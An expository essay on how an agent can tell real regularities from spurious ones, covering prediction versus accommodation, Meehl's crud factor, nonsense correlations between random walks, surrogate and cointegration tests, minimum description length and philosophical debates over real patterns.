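Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a position between these. A theory overfits when it follows the random errors in the data as well as the real pattern. They imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie, who end up with the same data. Penny built her theory from part of the data and accurately predicted the rest, while Annie fitted hers to all of it. If both propose the same theory, Penny's success gives no reason to trust hers more. The same is true if an outsider can inspect both theories and score them for fit and simplicity. But if the outsider knows neither the theories nor how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and the outsider has no comparable evidence about Annie.

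This seems right, and it fits the rest of the statistics. The strength of the evidence depends on how many alternatives someone tried and how freely they adjusted them. If there is a record of that, knowing whether the hypothesis came before the data adds nothing, but without a record, a correct prediction is a good substitute.

Deborah Mayo's examples support the same point. A teacher who calculates a class's average test score derives the figure from the data, but there is no reason to distrust it, because a wrong average would not have fitted the scores. Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found several high correlations, but a search that wide would probably have found some even if no real ones existed.

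Fitting a theory to data after they are collected can have an advantage over predicting them. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who has already committed to a theory has a motive to fake data that agree with it. That motive is missing if the data came before the theory. This matters mainly to an agent that relies on reports from others rather than on its own sensors.

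### When everything correlates with everything

Chance patterns are one problem, and Meehl described the opposite one. He argued that in psychology and sociology almost every pair of traits really is correlated, at least slightly, because each trait depends on many genetic and environmental causes that are themselves correlated. He called this the crud factor. For men and women to have exactly the same average on even an arbitrary trait, such as speed at naming colours, all of those influences would have to balance perfectly, which he thought "simply would never happen".

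Meehl and David Lykken compared 15 variables from a 1966 survey of 57,000 high school seniors in Minnesota, including father's occupation, number of siblings, religion and whether the student liked school. All 105 pairs showed a statistically significant relation. When they split leisure activities and school clubs into separate items, which gave 990 pairs, 92% were significant. For example, only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. Meehl insisted that these relations were "facts about the world" rather than flukes, some easy to explain and others completely baffling.

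So many correlations passed the significance test because the sample was large. With 57,000 people, an r of about 0.008 is significant at the 5% level, even though it accounts for less than one part in ten thousand of the variation in either quantity. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not help here, because the null model of zero correlation really is false, so rejecting it proves very little.

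Meehl argued that crud is often not tiny, so an agent can't avoid it just by ignoring tiny correlations. He put a typical correlation between scales of the MMPI, a standard personality test, at 0.35 to 0.40. He then imagined researchers who pick a theory and a pair of variables separately at random, and pretend that the theory predicts a positive correlation between the variables. If every pair correlates at 0.30 in one direction or the other, and each study has 100 subjects, about 86% of the studies will find a significant correlation, and about half of those will find it in the "predicted" direction. Theories with no connection to the data would therefore pass about 43% of their tests.

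Meehl exempted experiments from the crud factor if the researcher sets the quantity of interest and assigns subjects at random, since this makes the quantity independent of the subjects' existing characteristics. The factor's size in other fields remains unclear, and he admitted that nobody had accurate figures even for his own field. Orben and Lakens's review, *Crud (Re)Defined*, found that researchers now often cite the crud factor to dismiss small but statistically significant effects, and that many of them don't understand the idea well.

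An agent should use the typical correlation in its environment as its null model, rather than zero correlation. It can pair up quantities at random, measure how strongly they correlate, and check whether the pattern of interest stands out. A model that predicts how large the correlation should be provides an even better test. The glider's speed similarly predicts the timing of a correlation, with a delay of exactly 100 steps between the two sensors.

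### Which instances are real?

Even when a pattern is beyond doubt, a particular instance of it may be a coincidence. About one in a hundred A-B events is a coincidence, so if the scientists have seen ten, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one had nothing to do with a glider. Collecting more events will help them estimate the one-in-a-hundred rate more precisely, but it won't show them which events are coincidences. With only the two sensors, they can only give every event the same 99% chance of being real.

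ARC proposes to sort the instances by looking inside a model of the environment. The scientists train a model to predict the sensor readings well, then look within it for an explanation of why A-B events are so common. In ARC's example, the model fills a grid with live cells at random and runs the rules of the Game of Life. The simplest explanation treats all cells as independent. It predicts no link between A and B, so it is incomplete. A better explanation adds that the five cells of a glider appear by chance at the start, and that the glider crosses A and then B without hitting anything on the way. This predicts a rate of about 0.004%, which is less than half the true rate but forty times the rate expected from coincidence.

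To classify a particular A-B event, the scientists check whether those steps happened in that case. They attribute the event to a single glider if one formed and met no debris, but not if two unrelated gliders crossed A and B, even though the readings are identical.

Rare mechanisms complicate this. Another arrangement of cells, called an acorn, might occasionally set off both sensors as it expands, and a full explanation of the A-B correlation would include it. ARC proposes looking for any explanation that covers nearly all of the correlation in the training data, say 99.9%, but does not cover the new event. If one exists, the scientists flag the event as possibly not a glider. An explanation that leaves out acorns still covers nearly all of the correlation, so the scientists would flag events that acorns cause.

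ARC acknowledges two difficulties. First, the method may reject real gliders. A glider gun is an arrangement of cells that emits a stream of gliders, and if one formed by accident, its gliders would not have appeared in the way the explanation describes. ARC hoped to solve this by looking for the latest common cause of the two firings and ignoring how that cause came about, but was "just not sure" that this would work. Second, the scientists could end up flagging everything, which would make the method useless. Every event has some feature that was rare in training, such as a particular cell being alive at a particular moment. An explanation limited to cases without that feature would still cover nearly all of the training data but would miss the new event. ARC hoped to rule out such artificial restrictions by requiring an explanation to cover every case in which its reasoning still holds.

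## Correcting for trends and memory in the data

Calculations that treat each timestep as an independent draw fail when observations resemble the ones before them, as they do in most environments. A river that is high today, for example, will probably be high tomorrow. Statisticians call this kind of memory autocorrelation. A thousand readings from an autocorrelated series contain less evidence than a thousand independent draws, sometimes so much less that ordinary statistical tests are useless.

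### Yule's artificial series

To explain how church weddings and mortality could correlate so strongly, Yule imagined two quantities that rise and fall in smooth waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation, r, is zero over a whole cycle. But over a short stretch both waves are nearly straight lines, so r is usually close to +1 or −1, depending on where the stretch falls, and is least often near its true value of zero.

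He then built unrelated series of ten values from random numbers and calculated 600 correlations for each of three types of series. One type was a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. In another, each step also resembled the step before, so the series moved in long sweeps.

| Type of series | Correlations beyond ±0.9, out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | 1 |
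| Random walks | 16 |
| Walks whose steps resemble the previous step | 220 |

The null model almost entirely determines how surprising the 0.95 correlation between weddings and mortality is. Under the ordinary test, chance would almost never produce a correlation that strong, but 131 of the 600 correlations among Yule's sweeping series were at least as strong, positive or negative.

Yule expected that a long enough record would bring r back to its true value. For random walks, he was wrong.

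### Why a longer record doesn't help

A random walk has no level to return to. A walk of 10,000 steps typically strays ten times as far as a walk of 100 steps, in swings that last a hundred times as long, so graphs of the two drawn at the same size look alike except in fine detail. The coefficient r does not depend on scale, so its value for two unrelated walks varies just as widely when the walks are long as when they are short. A few large swings dominate any walk, and in two unrelated walks these often happen to rise and fall together or move in opposite directions.

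In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner derived a standard deviation of about 0.49 for the correlation (r) between two independent random walks. In their simulation with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of r values ran from −0.83 to +0.83. For 10,000 independent observations, that range would be about −0.02 to +0.02.

Other measures of correlation have the same problem. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, studied Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, which use only the order of the values. For walks of 2,000 steps, the usual tests for both found a relation in about 94% of independent pairs. In a companion paper, *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) studied distance correlation, which can detect dependence of any shape. It averaged 0.50 between independent walks of 5,000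 steps, but only 0.025 between the steps themselves.

Economists encountered the problem in regression, which fits an equation to predict one series from others. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of independent 50-step walks and used one walk in each pair to predict the other. A standard test at the 5% level found a relation in about three quarters of the pairs. They estimated that the test statistic would have to exceed 11.2 to be significant, rather than the usual 2. With five unrelated walks as predictors, the test found a relation 96% of the time. Phillips, in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, later proved that the statistic grows without limit as the walks get longer, so more data makes the false result look more certain.

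A pattern in the equation's errors is a sign that the correlation may be spurious. The Durbin-Watson statistic is about 2 when successive errors are unrelated and near 0 when each closely resembles the last. It averaged 0.32 in Granger and Newbold's regressions of one random walk on another. They concluded that an equation with strongly autocorrelated errors is misspecified, however well it fits.

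### How many observations a record is worth

Memory usually fades. A heated room drifts back towards the thermostat's setting, for example. A simple model is

x(t) = φ × x(t−1) + a random shock,

where φ is the share of each value that carries over to the next. If φ is 0 the series has no memory, and if φ is 1 it is a random walk.

Take two independent series with carry-overs φ and φ*. The coefficient r depends on the average product of their values at the same timestep. After k steps, one series retains φ^k of its value and the other φ*^k, so products k steps apart have a correlation of (φφ*)^k. This raises the variance of the average by a factor of

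1 + 2[φφ* + (φφ*)² + (φφ*)³ + …] = (1 + φφ*) / (1 − φφ*).

If each series carries over 0.9 of its value from one step to the next, φφ* is 0.81 and the correction factor is 1.81/0.19, or about 9.5. Dividing 1,000 observations by this factor gives an effective sample size of about 105. The threshold for significance at the 5% level then rises from 1.96/√1000, or 0.06, to 1.96/√105, or 0.19. If an agent finds an r of 0.12 between two such series, the ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.00015, but the corrected test gives about 0.22.

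The formula also implies that the ordinary test works if either series has no memory, because φφ* is then zero. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, confirmed this in simulations. When one series had no memory, false alarms stayed near 5% even if the other was a random walk. But when φ and φ* were both 0.9, the ordinary test gave false alarms in about 52% of independent pairs, whether the record had 100 observations or 10,000. A longer record doesn't help because it brings r closer to zero but lowers the threshold in the same proportion. A common correction, which estimates the memory from the data, reduced false alarms to 31% with 100 observations and 13% with 10,000.

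The effective sample size falls quickly as the carry-over approaches 1. At 0.99, 1,000 observations count as about ten. The formula is unreliable when the record isn't much longer than the memory. For 20 observations and a carry-over of 0.9, it gives r a variance of 0.48, which seems too high, since even between random walks r has a variance of only 0.24.

When memory fades, meaning each value carries over only a fraction of the previous one, an agent can overcome its effect by collecting more data. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (Ernst and Huang, 2023) proves that the measured correlation, r, then settles towards its true value at the usual rate. More data doesn't solve the problem for a random walk, where the carry-over is 1, and a short record may not reveal whether the carry-over is 0.99 or 1.

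### Why shuffling single timesteps fails

Shuffling the timesteps of one series needs no formula, but it also gives false alarms on random walks. Zhu and Xie tried it on 300 pairs of independent random walks. At the 5% level, the test found a relation in 94% of pairs with 100 steps and in every pair with 500. They also proved that the false alarm rate approaches 100% as the walks get longer. When they shuffled the changes between timesteps instead of the walks' values, the rate was about 5%, which is correct for a test at that level.

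Shuffling a random walk removes its slow swings, so its correlation with another walk is close to zero and gets closer as the record grows. The correlation between the original walks still varies widely, however long the record is. A small p-value from a shuffle test may therefore be due only to memory in the series.

A better null model keeps the memory and removes only the link. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) describes how to make such surrogate series, which researchers use mainly to test for nonlinear behaviour:

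1. Break the original series into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform.
2. Keep the strength of each wave but randomise its timing.
3. Add the waves back together.
4. Replace the resulting values with the original ones in the same rank order, and repeat the process until the surrogate's memory and values both match the original's.

The agent can then correlate many surrogates of one series with the other series and check whether the real r is extreme compared with those correlations. For two series of 1,000 observations, each with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, the surrogate correlations should have a standard deviation of about 0.1, as expected from the effective sample size of 105.

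The basic surrogate test assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its average, spread and memory stay the same over time. Surrogates are stationary by construction, so a series with a trend may differ from them for that reason alone. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) addresses this by cutting the record into roughly stationary segments and making a surrogate of each. *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) describes a method that preserves the local mean and variance. The agent still has to decide which slow movements to keep in the surrogates, and the test may miss a real link between those movements.

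For random walks, the agent can simulate the null model directly. Xie and Zhu did this for the rank coefficients and found 5% thresholds of 0.81 for Spearman's and 0.60 for Kendall's. These brought false alarms back to about 5%, even when the steps didn't follow a bell curve. But tests with thresholds this high will miss many real links. In one of their examples, the steps of one walk completely determine those of the other, yet for long walks the corrected tests detect a link only about 5% of the time, no more often than for independent walks.

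### Differencing, cointegration and detrending

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. This turns a random walk back into its independent steps, for which the ordinary tests work. Granger and Newbold cite a regression that predicted British consumption from spending and the money stock between 1947 and 1962. It accounted for 99% of the variation in the original values but none of the variation in their changes. They recommended differencing any series with strong memory, but not as a universal cure. When they added independent noise to their random walks, tests on the changes gave false alarms about twice as often as they should.

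Differencing also changes the question, because a link between two levels may not show up in their short-term changes. Suppose two sensors measure the same random walk, with steps of standard deviation 1, and each adds its own independent error of standard deviation 5. Over 1,000 timesteps, the correlation between the readings will typically be around 0.8, which isn't significant for random walks. The changes in the readings are almost all measurement error, so their correlation is only about 0.02, well below the usual significance threshold of 0.06. Neither test would reveal that the two sensors measure the same thing.

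The difference between the two readings does reveal it. Each reading wanders without limit, but the gap between them is usually about 7 units or less, however long the record. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders like a random walk but some combination of them doesn't. The Engle-Granger test, as the software company Estima describes it, uses one series to predict the other and then checks whether the errors form a random walk. If they do, the regression is probably spurious. The test needs stricter thresholds than usual because regression picks the combination that fits best, which makes the errors look steadier than they are.

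Cointegration tests assume that each series is a random walk or close to one, and they detect only links that keep the levels from drifting apart. Two walks whose steps have a correlation of 0.5 can drift apart indefinitely, so they aren't cointegrated, but differencing would reveal the link quickly. An agent that doesn't know what kind of link to expect should try both cointegration tests and differencing. Granger and Newbold also suggested modelling both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

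Detrending means fitting a line or curve to each series and keeping only the deviations from it. It is appropriate if the environment follows a fixed trend with brief disturbances. But a random walk often looks as though it has a trend, and subtracting one leaves deviations that still have long swings. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, found that standard tests are poor at distinguishing between a fixed trend and a random walk, although the Durbin-Watson statistic helps. Box and Newbold (1971), in *Comments on a Paper of Coen et al*, responded to a claim that car production helped predict British share prices. They plotted the correlations between the two detrended series at various delays, beside the same plot for two unrelated, detrended random walks.

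### Comparing separate episodes

If an agent can restart its environment, it can avoid most of these difficulties. Suppose it runs the environment 100 times and records two quantities at step 500 of each run. If the runs don't affect one another, these are 100 independent pairs, and the ordinary threshold of about 0.2 applies even if both quantities are random walks. A fixed trend doesn't change the correlation, because it adds the same amount at step 500 in every run.

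Calculating r over time within each run and then checking whether the results agree would be a mistake, because the same trends can recur in every run. If a robot's battery runs down during every shift while the building warms up, battery level and temperature will be negatively correlated on every shift, even if neither affects the other. Comparing readings from the same minute of each shift, across many shifts, would show whether the battery is unusually low on unusually warm days.

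A single run can also give the wrong sign for a real correlation. Yule took two waves with a true correlation of +0.5 and looked at stretches a fifth of a cycle long. About a third of the stretches gave a negative correlation, and about one in eight gave one below −0.8.

### Venetian sea levels and British bread prices

In *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices*, the philosopher Elliott Sober imagined that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain both rise steadily, each for purely local reasons. The example is hard to settle because nobody can rerun European history.

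| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

The correlation coefficient for these figures is 0.99. Each quantity is above its own average in four of the eight years, and they are the same four years. If the quantities were independent, both would be above average in about two years. Sober presents this as a counterexample to the principle that two correlated things must have a common cause if neither causes the other.

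Iñaki San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* sets out Sober's argument and the replies to it. Sober considers three explanations for the correlation. His setup of the example rules out the first, a hidden common cause. He rejects the second, an unrepresentative sample, because the correlation would persist over a longer period. He accepts the third, that the data mix populations with different causal structures. The correlation therefore has a causal explanation but no common cause.

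Kevin Hoover replied that Sober's figures show only an association in a sample. He uses "correlation" for a property of the probability model behind the data, and holds that only correlations in this sense reveal how a system works. When averages change over time, r doesn't generally measure that kind of dependence. If history were rerun many times under Sober's assumptions, the reruns with an unusually high sea in year 8 would not tend to have unusually expensive bread that year. Differencing also supports his point, because the correlation between the yearly changes in Sober's figures is 0.47, and with only seven changes it would have to reach about 0.75 to be significant.

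San Pedro accepts Hoover's distinction but sees no reason why a single probability model can't cover the figures. He draws on Daniel Steel, who showed that mixing two populations can create a correlation that neither has on its own. The sea level and the bread price are both below average in years 1 to 4 and both above average in years 5 to 8. Within either half, knowing whether the sea level is above average doesn't help you predict whether the bread price is, but in the combined data it lets you predict this with certainty. Steel concluded that the correlation is genuine and has no common cause, and is therefore a counterexample.

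San Pedro points out that the correlation disappears once you know whether a year falls in the later half, so that fact formally counts as a common cause. But he admits he can't make sense of a date as a cause. A theorem also guarantees that any probability model can be extended to include a formal common cause for any finite set of correlations, so finding one shows little. He calls the correlation "purely formal". Two rising series are bound to be above average in the same years, so there is no improbable coincidence to explain. In his view, whether Sober has a counterexample depends on whether purely formal correlations need a causal explanation.

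Sober is right that the sea levels and bread prices are correlated in an ordinary sense. If you picked one of the eight years at random, knowing the sea level would help you guess the price of bread, even with no causal link between them. But Hoover is right that this doesn't show the two processes to be dependent, and an agent needs to know whether they are if it wants to learn how its environment works. San Pedro is also right that the match is unsurprising, as Yule's sweeping series show.

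However, San Pedro's formal common cause removes only the correlation between being above average in one quantity and being above average in the other. Within years 5 to 8, the levels themselves still correlate at r = 0.96. Knowing the exact year would remove that correlation too, but each year has only one pair of readings, so there would be nothing left to correlate. An agent with a single history therefore can't test for dependence without assuming something about how the series behave over time, such as that the changes in different years are draws from the same source.

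## Deciding which regularities are real enough to keep

An agent that has corrected for search and for trends may still have thousands of regularities, some of which aren't worth remembering because they are too slight or too awkward to state. A significance test doesn't help much here, because it doesn't measure how useful a regularity is. The agent can use description length instead, keeping a regularity if stating it takes fewer bits than it saves in describing the observations.

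Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle, or MDL. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* explains it with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from coin flips, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third is irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, which is enough to compress it to about 7,200 bits.

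The agent chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to record the data D with its help. If H gives the data a probability P, recording them takes −log₂ P bits. An event to which H gives a probability of one half therefore costs one bit, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand costs about ten.

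Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, compares models of the short string 0110111001101110. He counts one bit for each digit in the model and one for each digit it gets wrong. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the whole string takes 16. (Repeating 01101110 twice is better than any of these, at 8 bits with no errors.) This count is too low for inaccurate models, since a real code must also record where the errors fall.

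### What the A-B rule saves

Suppose a scientist in the sensor world wants to send B's record to a colleague who already has A's. Without a rule linking the sensors, B has a 0.1% chance of firing at every timestep. With the rule "B follows A after 100 steps one time in ten", the chance is 10% at the 1,000 timesteps that come 100 steps after A fires, and 0.09% at all others. Over a million timesteps, the message lengths are as follows.

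| Timesteps | Firings of B | Bits without the rule | Bits with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that fall 100 steps after A fires | 100 | 998 | 469 |
| The other 999,000 | 900 | 10,410 | 10,403 |
| Total | 1,000 | 11,408 | 10,872 |

The rule saves 536 bits. To state it, the scientist must pick one pair of sensors and one delay from about a billion candidates, which takes log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 30 bits. Stating the rate of one in ten to a useful precision takes another 5 to 10 bits. The full statement therefore takes about 35 to 40 bits, far fewer than the rule saves, so the rule is clearly worth keeping.

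Over 10,000 timesteps, A fires about ten times and B follows once. The rule then saves only about 5 bits, so the agent should leave it out. The gliders are just as real in the shorter record, but the agent doesn't yet have enough evidence to distinguish this pair from the many other candidate pairs. At around 70,000 timesteps, the rule starts to save more bits than it takes to describe.

The number of bits needed to describe a correlation also depends on what the agent already knows. If the people who installed the sensors had told it that one of ten particular pairs was connected, and at what delay, naming the pair would take only about 3 bits. Saving five bits in describing the data would then nearly offset all the bits needed to describe the correlation.

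### Why the price of a name corrects for a wide search

Counting the 30 bits needed to name a rule corrects for having tried a billion rules, as a Bonferroni correction would. A rule that saves k bits on a record gives that record a probability 2^k times higher than the null model does. The rule's probabilities for all possible records can't add up to more than 1, so under the null model the chance of getting a record on which the rule saves at least k bits is at most 2^(−k). For k = 30, that is about one in a billion. An agent that tries a billion rules should therefore expect at most about one to save 30 bits by luck. To keep the risk of admitting any false rule to 5%, the agent needs to require a further 4.3 bits of savings.

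*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* (2009) derives the Bonferroni correction from the number of bits needed to name a candidate. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021), which is about finding unusual subgroups in a data set, likewise interprets the number of bits needed to state a model as a correction for testing many candidates.

The two methods give similar thresholds in the sensor world. In a search of 100,000 timesteps, a pair with five events saves fewer than 22 bits, so the agent rejects all 77 flukes that reach five events. Seven events save about 34 bits and eight save about 40, which puts the threshold at about eight, compared with seven under Bonferroni.

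In large samples, description length is stricter than an ordinary significance test. The correlation of 0.008 that was significant among Meehl's 57,000 students saves less than 3 bits, while stating its size to a sensible precision takes about 8, so description length would reject it even if the researcher had considered only one pair of variables. Description length doesn't get rid of the crud factor, though, because many of Meehl's correlations were much larger and would easily save more bits than they take to state.

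Counting the bits a rule saves can still lead an agent to mistake shared drift for a real correlation if the null model is poor. Yule's correlation between church weddings and mortality saves about 78 bits over 46 years compared with a code that treats each year's figure as an independent draw. Most of that saving would disappear if the code were already based on each year resembling the last. The agent has to measure a rule's savings against the best description it can find without the rule.

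### Solomonoff's prior

The A-B rule belongs to a small family of rules in which one sensor follows another after a fixed delay. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff suggested considering every rule that a computer program can express. If a computer is fed random bits as its program, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). This probability is the program's weight, so each extra bit halves it. The prior probability of a record is the chance that a random program prints output that begins with that record. To predict the next observation, the agent takes all the programs that print the record so far and compares the total weight of those that print a 1 next with the total weight of those that print a 0.

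Description length can be expressed as a probability. Bayes' theorem multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gives to the data. If the prior is 2^(−L(H)), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, the hypothesis with the highest product also gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Solomonoff's method keeps the other hypotheses too, with smaller weights.

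Solomonoff's predictions are guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities of a stream of binary observations if some program can compute those probabilities. Over an endless record, the expected total of the squared errors is at most about 0.35 times the length of that program in bits. An agent that used this method would learn any computable environment, and would learn simple ones quickly.

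But no agent can use it exactly, because, as Grünwald notes, no computer program can find the shortest program for every data set. To be sure it had found the shortest, the agent would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop. An agent can find a shorter description than the one it has, but it can't in general rule out an even shorter one.

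The weights also depend on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters when the record is long enough. If it is 1,000 bits, two agents with different languages could still disagree about the A-B rule after a million timesteps, when the rule saves only 536 bits. After a billion timesteps the rule saves 536,000 bits, and the agents should agree.

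An experiment in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* illustrates how much the choice of code can matter. The simulated data had only 100 observations of 20 target quantities, each depending on four of 2,000 candidate predictors. One code specified the predictors separately for each target, while another specified each predictor once and applied it to all 20.

| True arrangement | Code | Real links found | Accepted links that were real |
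|---|---|---|---|
| All targets share the same four predictors | Shared | 100% | 80% |
| | Separate | 63% | 86% |
| Each target has its own four, chosen at random | Shared | 15% | 6% |
| | Separate | 58% | 84% |

An agent finds more of the environment's actual regularities when its code can describe them briefly, while a code built on a false assumption can be almost useless. The separate code was safer, but it missed over a third of the links that the shared code found when the shared code's assumption was true.

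Working versions of MDL use restricted languages in which the agent can compute the shortest description, although some regular sequences won't compress in them. The penalty for complexity still has to be chosen carefully, because the number of adjustable parameters in a formula is a poor guide to its flexibility. Grünwald describes a test of two formulas for how bright a light looks, one by Fechner and one by Stevens, each with two parameters. Researchers generated samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to them. Stevens's formula fitted better in 67% of the trials, even though it was the wrong one. Refined versions of MDL therefore penalize a model according to how many distinguishable patterns it can express.

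Preferring short descriptions doesn't require the world to be simple. Grünwald defends the preference as a strategy for small samples. If the true relation is a complicated curve, minimum description length (MDL) selects a crude approximation at first and more complex ones as data accumulate.

### Does compression make a pattern real?

*Real Patterns*, a 1991 paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposes that a pattern is real if the data has a description shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Dennett wanted to know whether beliefs are real, given that nobody may ever find one written in a brain, but he began with a simpler example. He printed frames of 900 dots in alternating black and white blocks and added different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. The blocks are a real pattern when a quarter of the dots are wrong,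 because recording the errors takes only about 730 bits, but describing the blocks saves nothing when half the dots are wrong.

Dennett's other test was prediction. He imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Dennett held that both patterns are real if both players do better than chance. Which one is better depends on how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort the player can put in, so there may be no single right pattern.

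These two tests are closely related. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from the null model, and a gambler divides each stake according to the A-B rule's probabilities. Each bit the rule saves doubles the gambler's money, so it would double 536 times over a million timesteps. But unlike a gambler who announces the rule in advance, an agent can invent a rule after seeing the data it compresses, so it must also count the bits needed to state the rule.

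Dennett also used the Game of Life as an example. Someone who knows about gliders can usually predict parts of the grid without calculating every cell. If a huge arrangement of cells were playing chess, an observer who recognised the game could predict the next move without calculating trillions of cells. He thought we predict one another in the same way when we talk about each other's beliefs.

Gładziejewski extends the idea to perception. On his account, people learn what objects their world contains by extracting patterns from sensory data. The brain might do this through predictive coding, transmitting only the differences between what it expected and what it received. Predictive coding is a form of MDL in which a good model of the environment leaves few errors to transmit.

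### Excluding redundant patterns

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross thought Dennett's tests let in too many patterns. For them, a real pattern must support predictions about things not yet observed and describe some data more compactly than a bit-by-bit copy. There must also be no simpler real pattern that makes it redundant, which means roughly that no physically possible device could work out the same data from something simpler.

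Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, show that Ladyman and Ross's definition doesn't keep redundant patterns out. In their example, the data set is two copies of A, which consists of three random 200-megabyte blocks, A1, A2 and A3. Since A is random, no description of the data set can be shorter than about 600 megabytes. Q is A1 with 200 megabytes of unrelated noise attached. It is 400 megabytes long and carries some information about the data, because it contains A1. Nothing that short can reproduce the whole data set, so nothing simpler than Q makes it redundant under the definition. Q therefore counts as real, even though half of it is noise.

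They fix this by asking whether a pattern adds anything once the agent has a simpler one. Q adds nothing to A1, which is shorter, so the agent can dispense with Q. They define a pattern as real if it carries information about some data set and no simpler pattern makes it dispensable.

This seems to be the right test for a rule with useless additions, but it still allows a lot of repetition. A1 passes, and so does any long piece of A1, because nothing shorter contains all of that piece's information, but an agent that already has A needs none of these pieces. Suñé and Martínez also admit that anyone can make a random string real by writing it down twice and calling the result a data set. They therefore restrict the definition to data that come from the world, but they don't settle exactly which data qualify.

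Other philosophers doubt that compression is enough. Tyler Millhouse argues in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) that the way data scientists work undermines Dennett's justification. Dennett treats a high-level model as a compressed record of a system's fine detail, but many useful models don't preserve that detail. For example, nobody can recover the positions of a gas's molecules from its pressure. A model can also describe a device's inputs and outputs perfectly but be wrong about what happens inside, since different algorithms can produce the same outputs.

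The Santa Fe Institute introduces Millhouse's work with a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show activity. Researchers designed the experiment to warn against seeing patterns that aren't there. Description length can help rule out such a pattern if it includes the bits needed to specify one spot among thousands. But it can't determine which algorithm a device is running when the agent sees only the outputs. Millhouse proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that translates the system's physical states into the states of the proposed pattern. This makes it harder to read a pattern into a system through an elaborate interpretation, but it requires access to the physical states, which the agent doesn't have.

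Millhouse still supports the approach. In *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), a University of Arizona interview about a book he co-edited, he argues that information theory can explain how we learn something about reality from an idealised model.

### McAllister's argument that every pattern is real

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, rejects the attempt to separate real patterns from spurious ones. He defines a pattern as any additive component of a data set, and noise as whatever remains after the pattern is subtracted. Since any string of numbers can be subtracted from any other of the same length, every data set contains every possible pattern, each with some amount of noise.

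Scientists find many patterns in the same data. Measurements of sea level show a bulge at the equator due to the earth's rotation, and broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, which put the sea near Iceland about 150 metres higher than near Sri Lanka. They also show smaller variations due to tides, currents and wind. Noise in one study can be evidence in another. Astronomers studying the spectra of stars ignored the marks left by ozone in the atmosphere, but R. Elizabeth Griffin later used them to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

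McAllister argues that if only some patterns correspond to structures in the world, there must be a detectable difference between those patterns and the rest. It must be detectable without already knowing which structures exist or relying on anyone's preferences. He finds that neither prediction nor compression provides such a difference.

His case against prediction starts from the fact that a pattern never simply disappears from new data, but remains there with more noise. A pattern "fails" only if its noise rises above the level in the original data, and he sees no reason why that level should separate real patterns from unreal ones. He then imagines a final data set that contains every observation science will ever make. Every pattern is in it, and the order in which people discovered them doesn't affect which are real.

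He is right about the order, as Keynes was about predictions in general. But the noise threshold comes from his own definition of a failed prediction. Dennett's test was whether a pattern predicts better than chance, so chance is the natural zero. An agent that keeps using one of the 77 flukes that reached five events in 100,000 timesteps will expect one sensor to follow the other 5% of the time, when the real figure is 0.1%. Over the next 100,000 timesteps, its predictions will be about 7 bits worse than with no rule at all, whereas the A-B rule, though very noisy, will make them about 54 bits better.

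McAllister's definition also doesn't require a pattern to have a rule that extends beyond the existing data. An agent needs such a rule to predict new data and test whether the pattern continues. A string of a million numbers doesn't specify the next value, and many different rules fit the same string. McAllister observes that the patterns scientists pick out usually have short formulas, but he doesn't make this part of the definition.

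To argue against using compression as the test, he imagines a real structure that produces a pattern P, and a bogus pattern Q that nothing causes. P gives the shortest description of the original data. He then changes the other causes at work until Q accounts for more of the data than P. Compression would now pick out Q, even though the structure behind P is still there.

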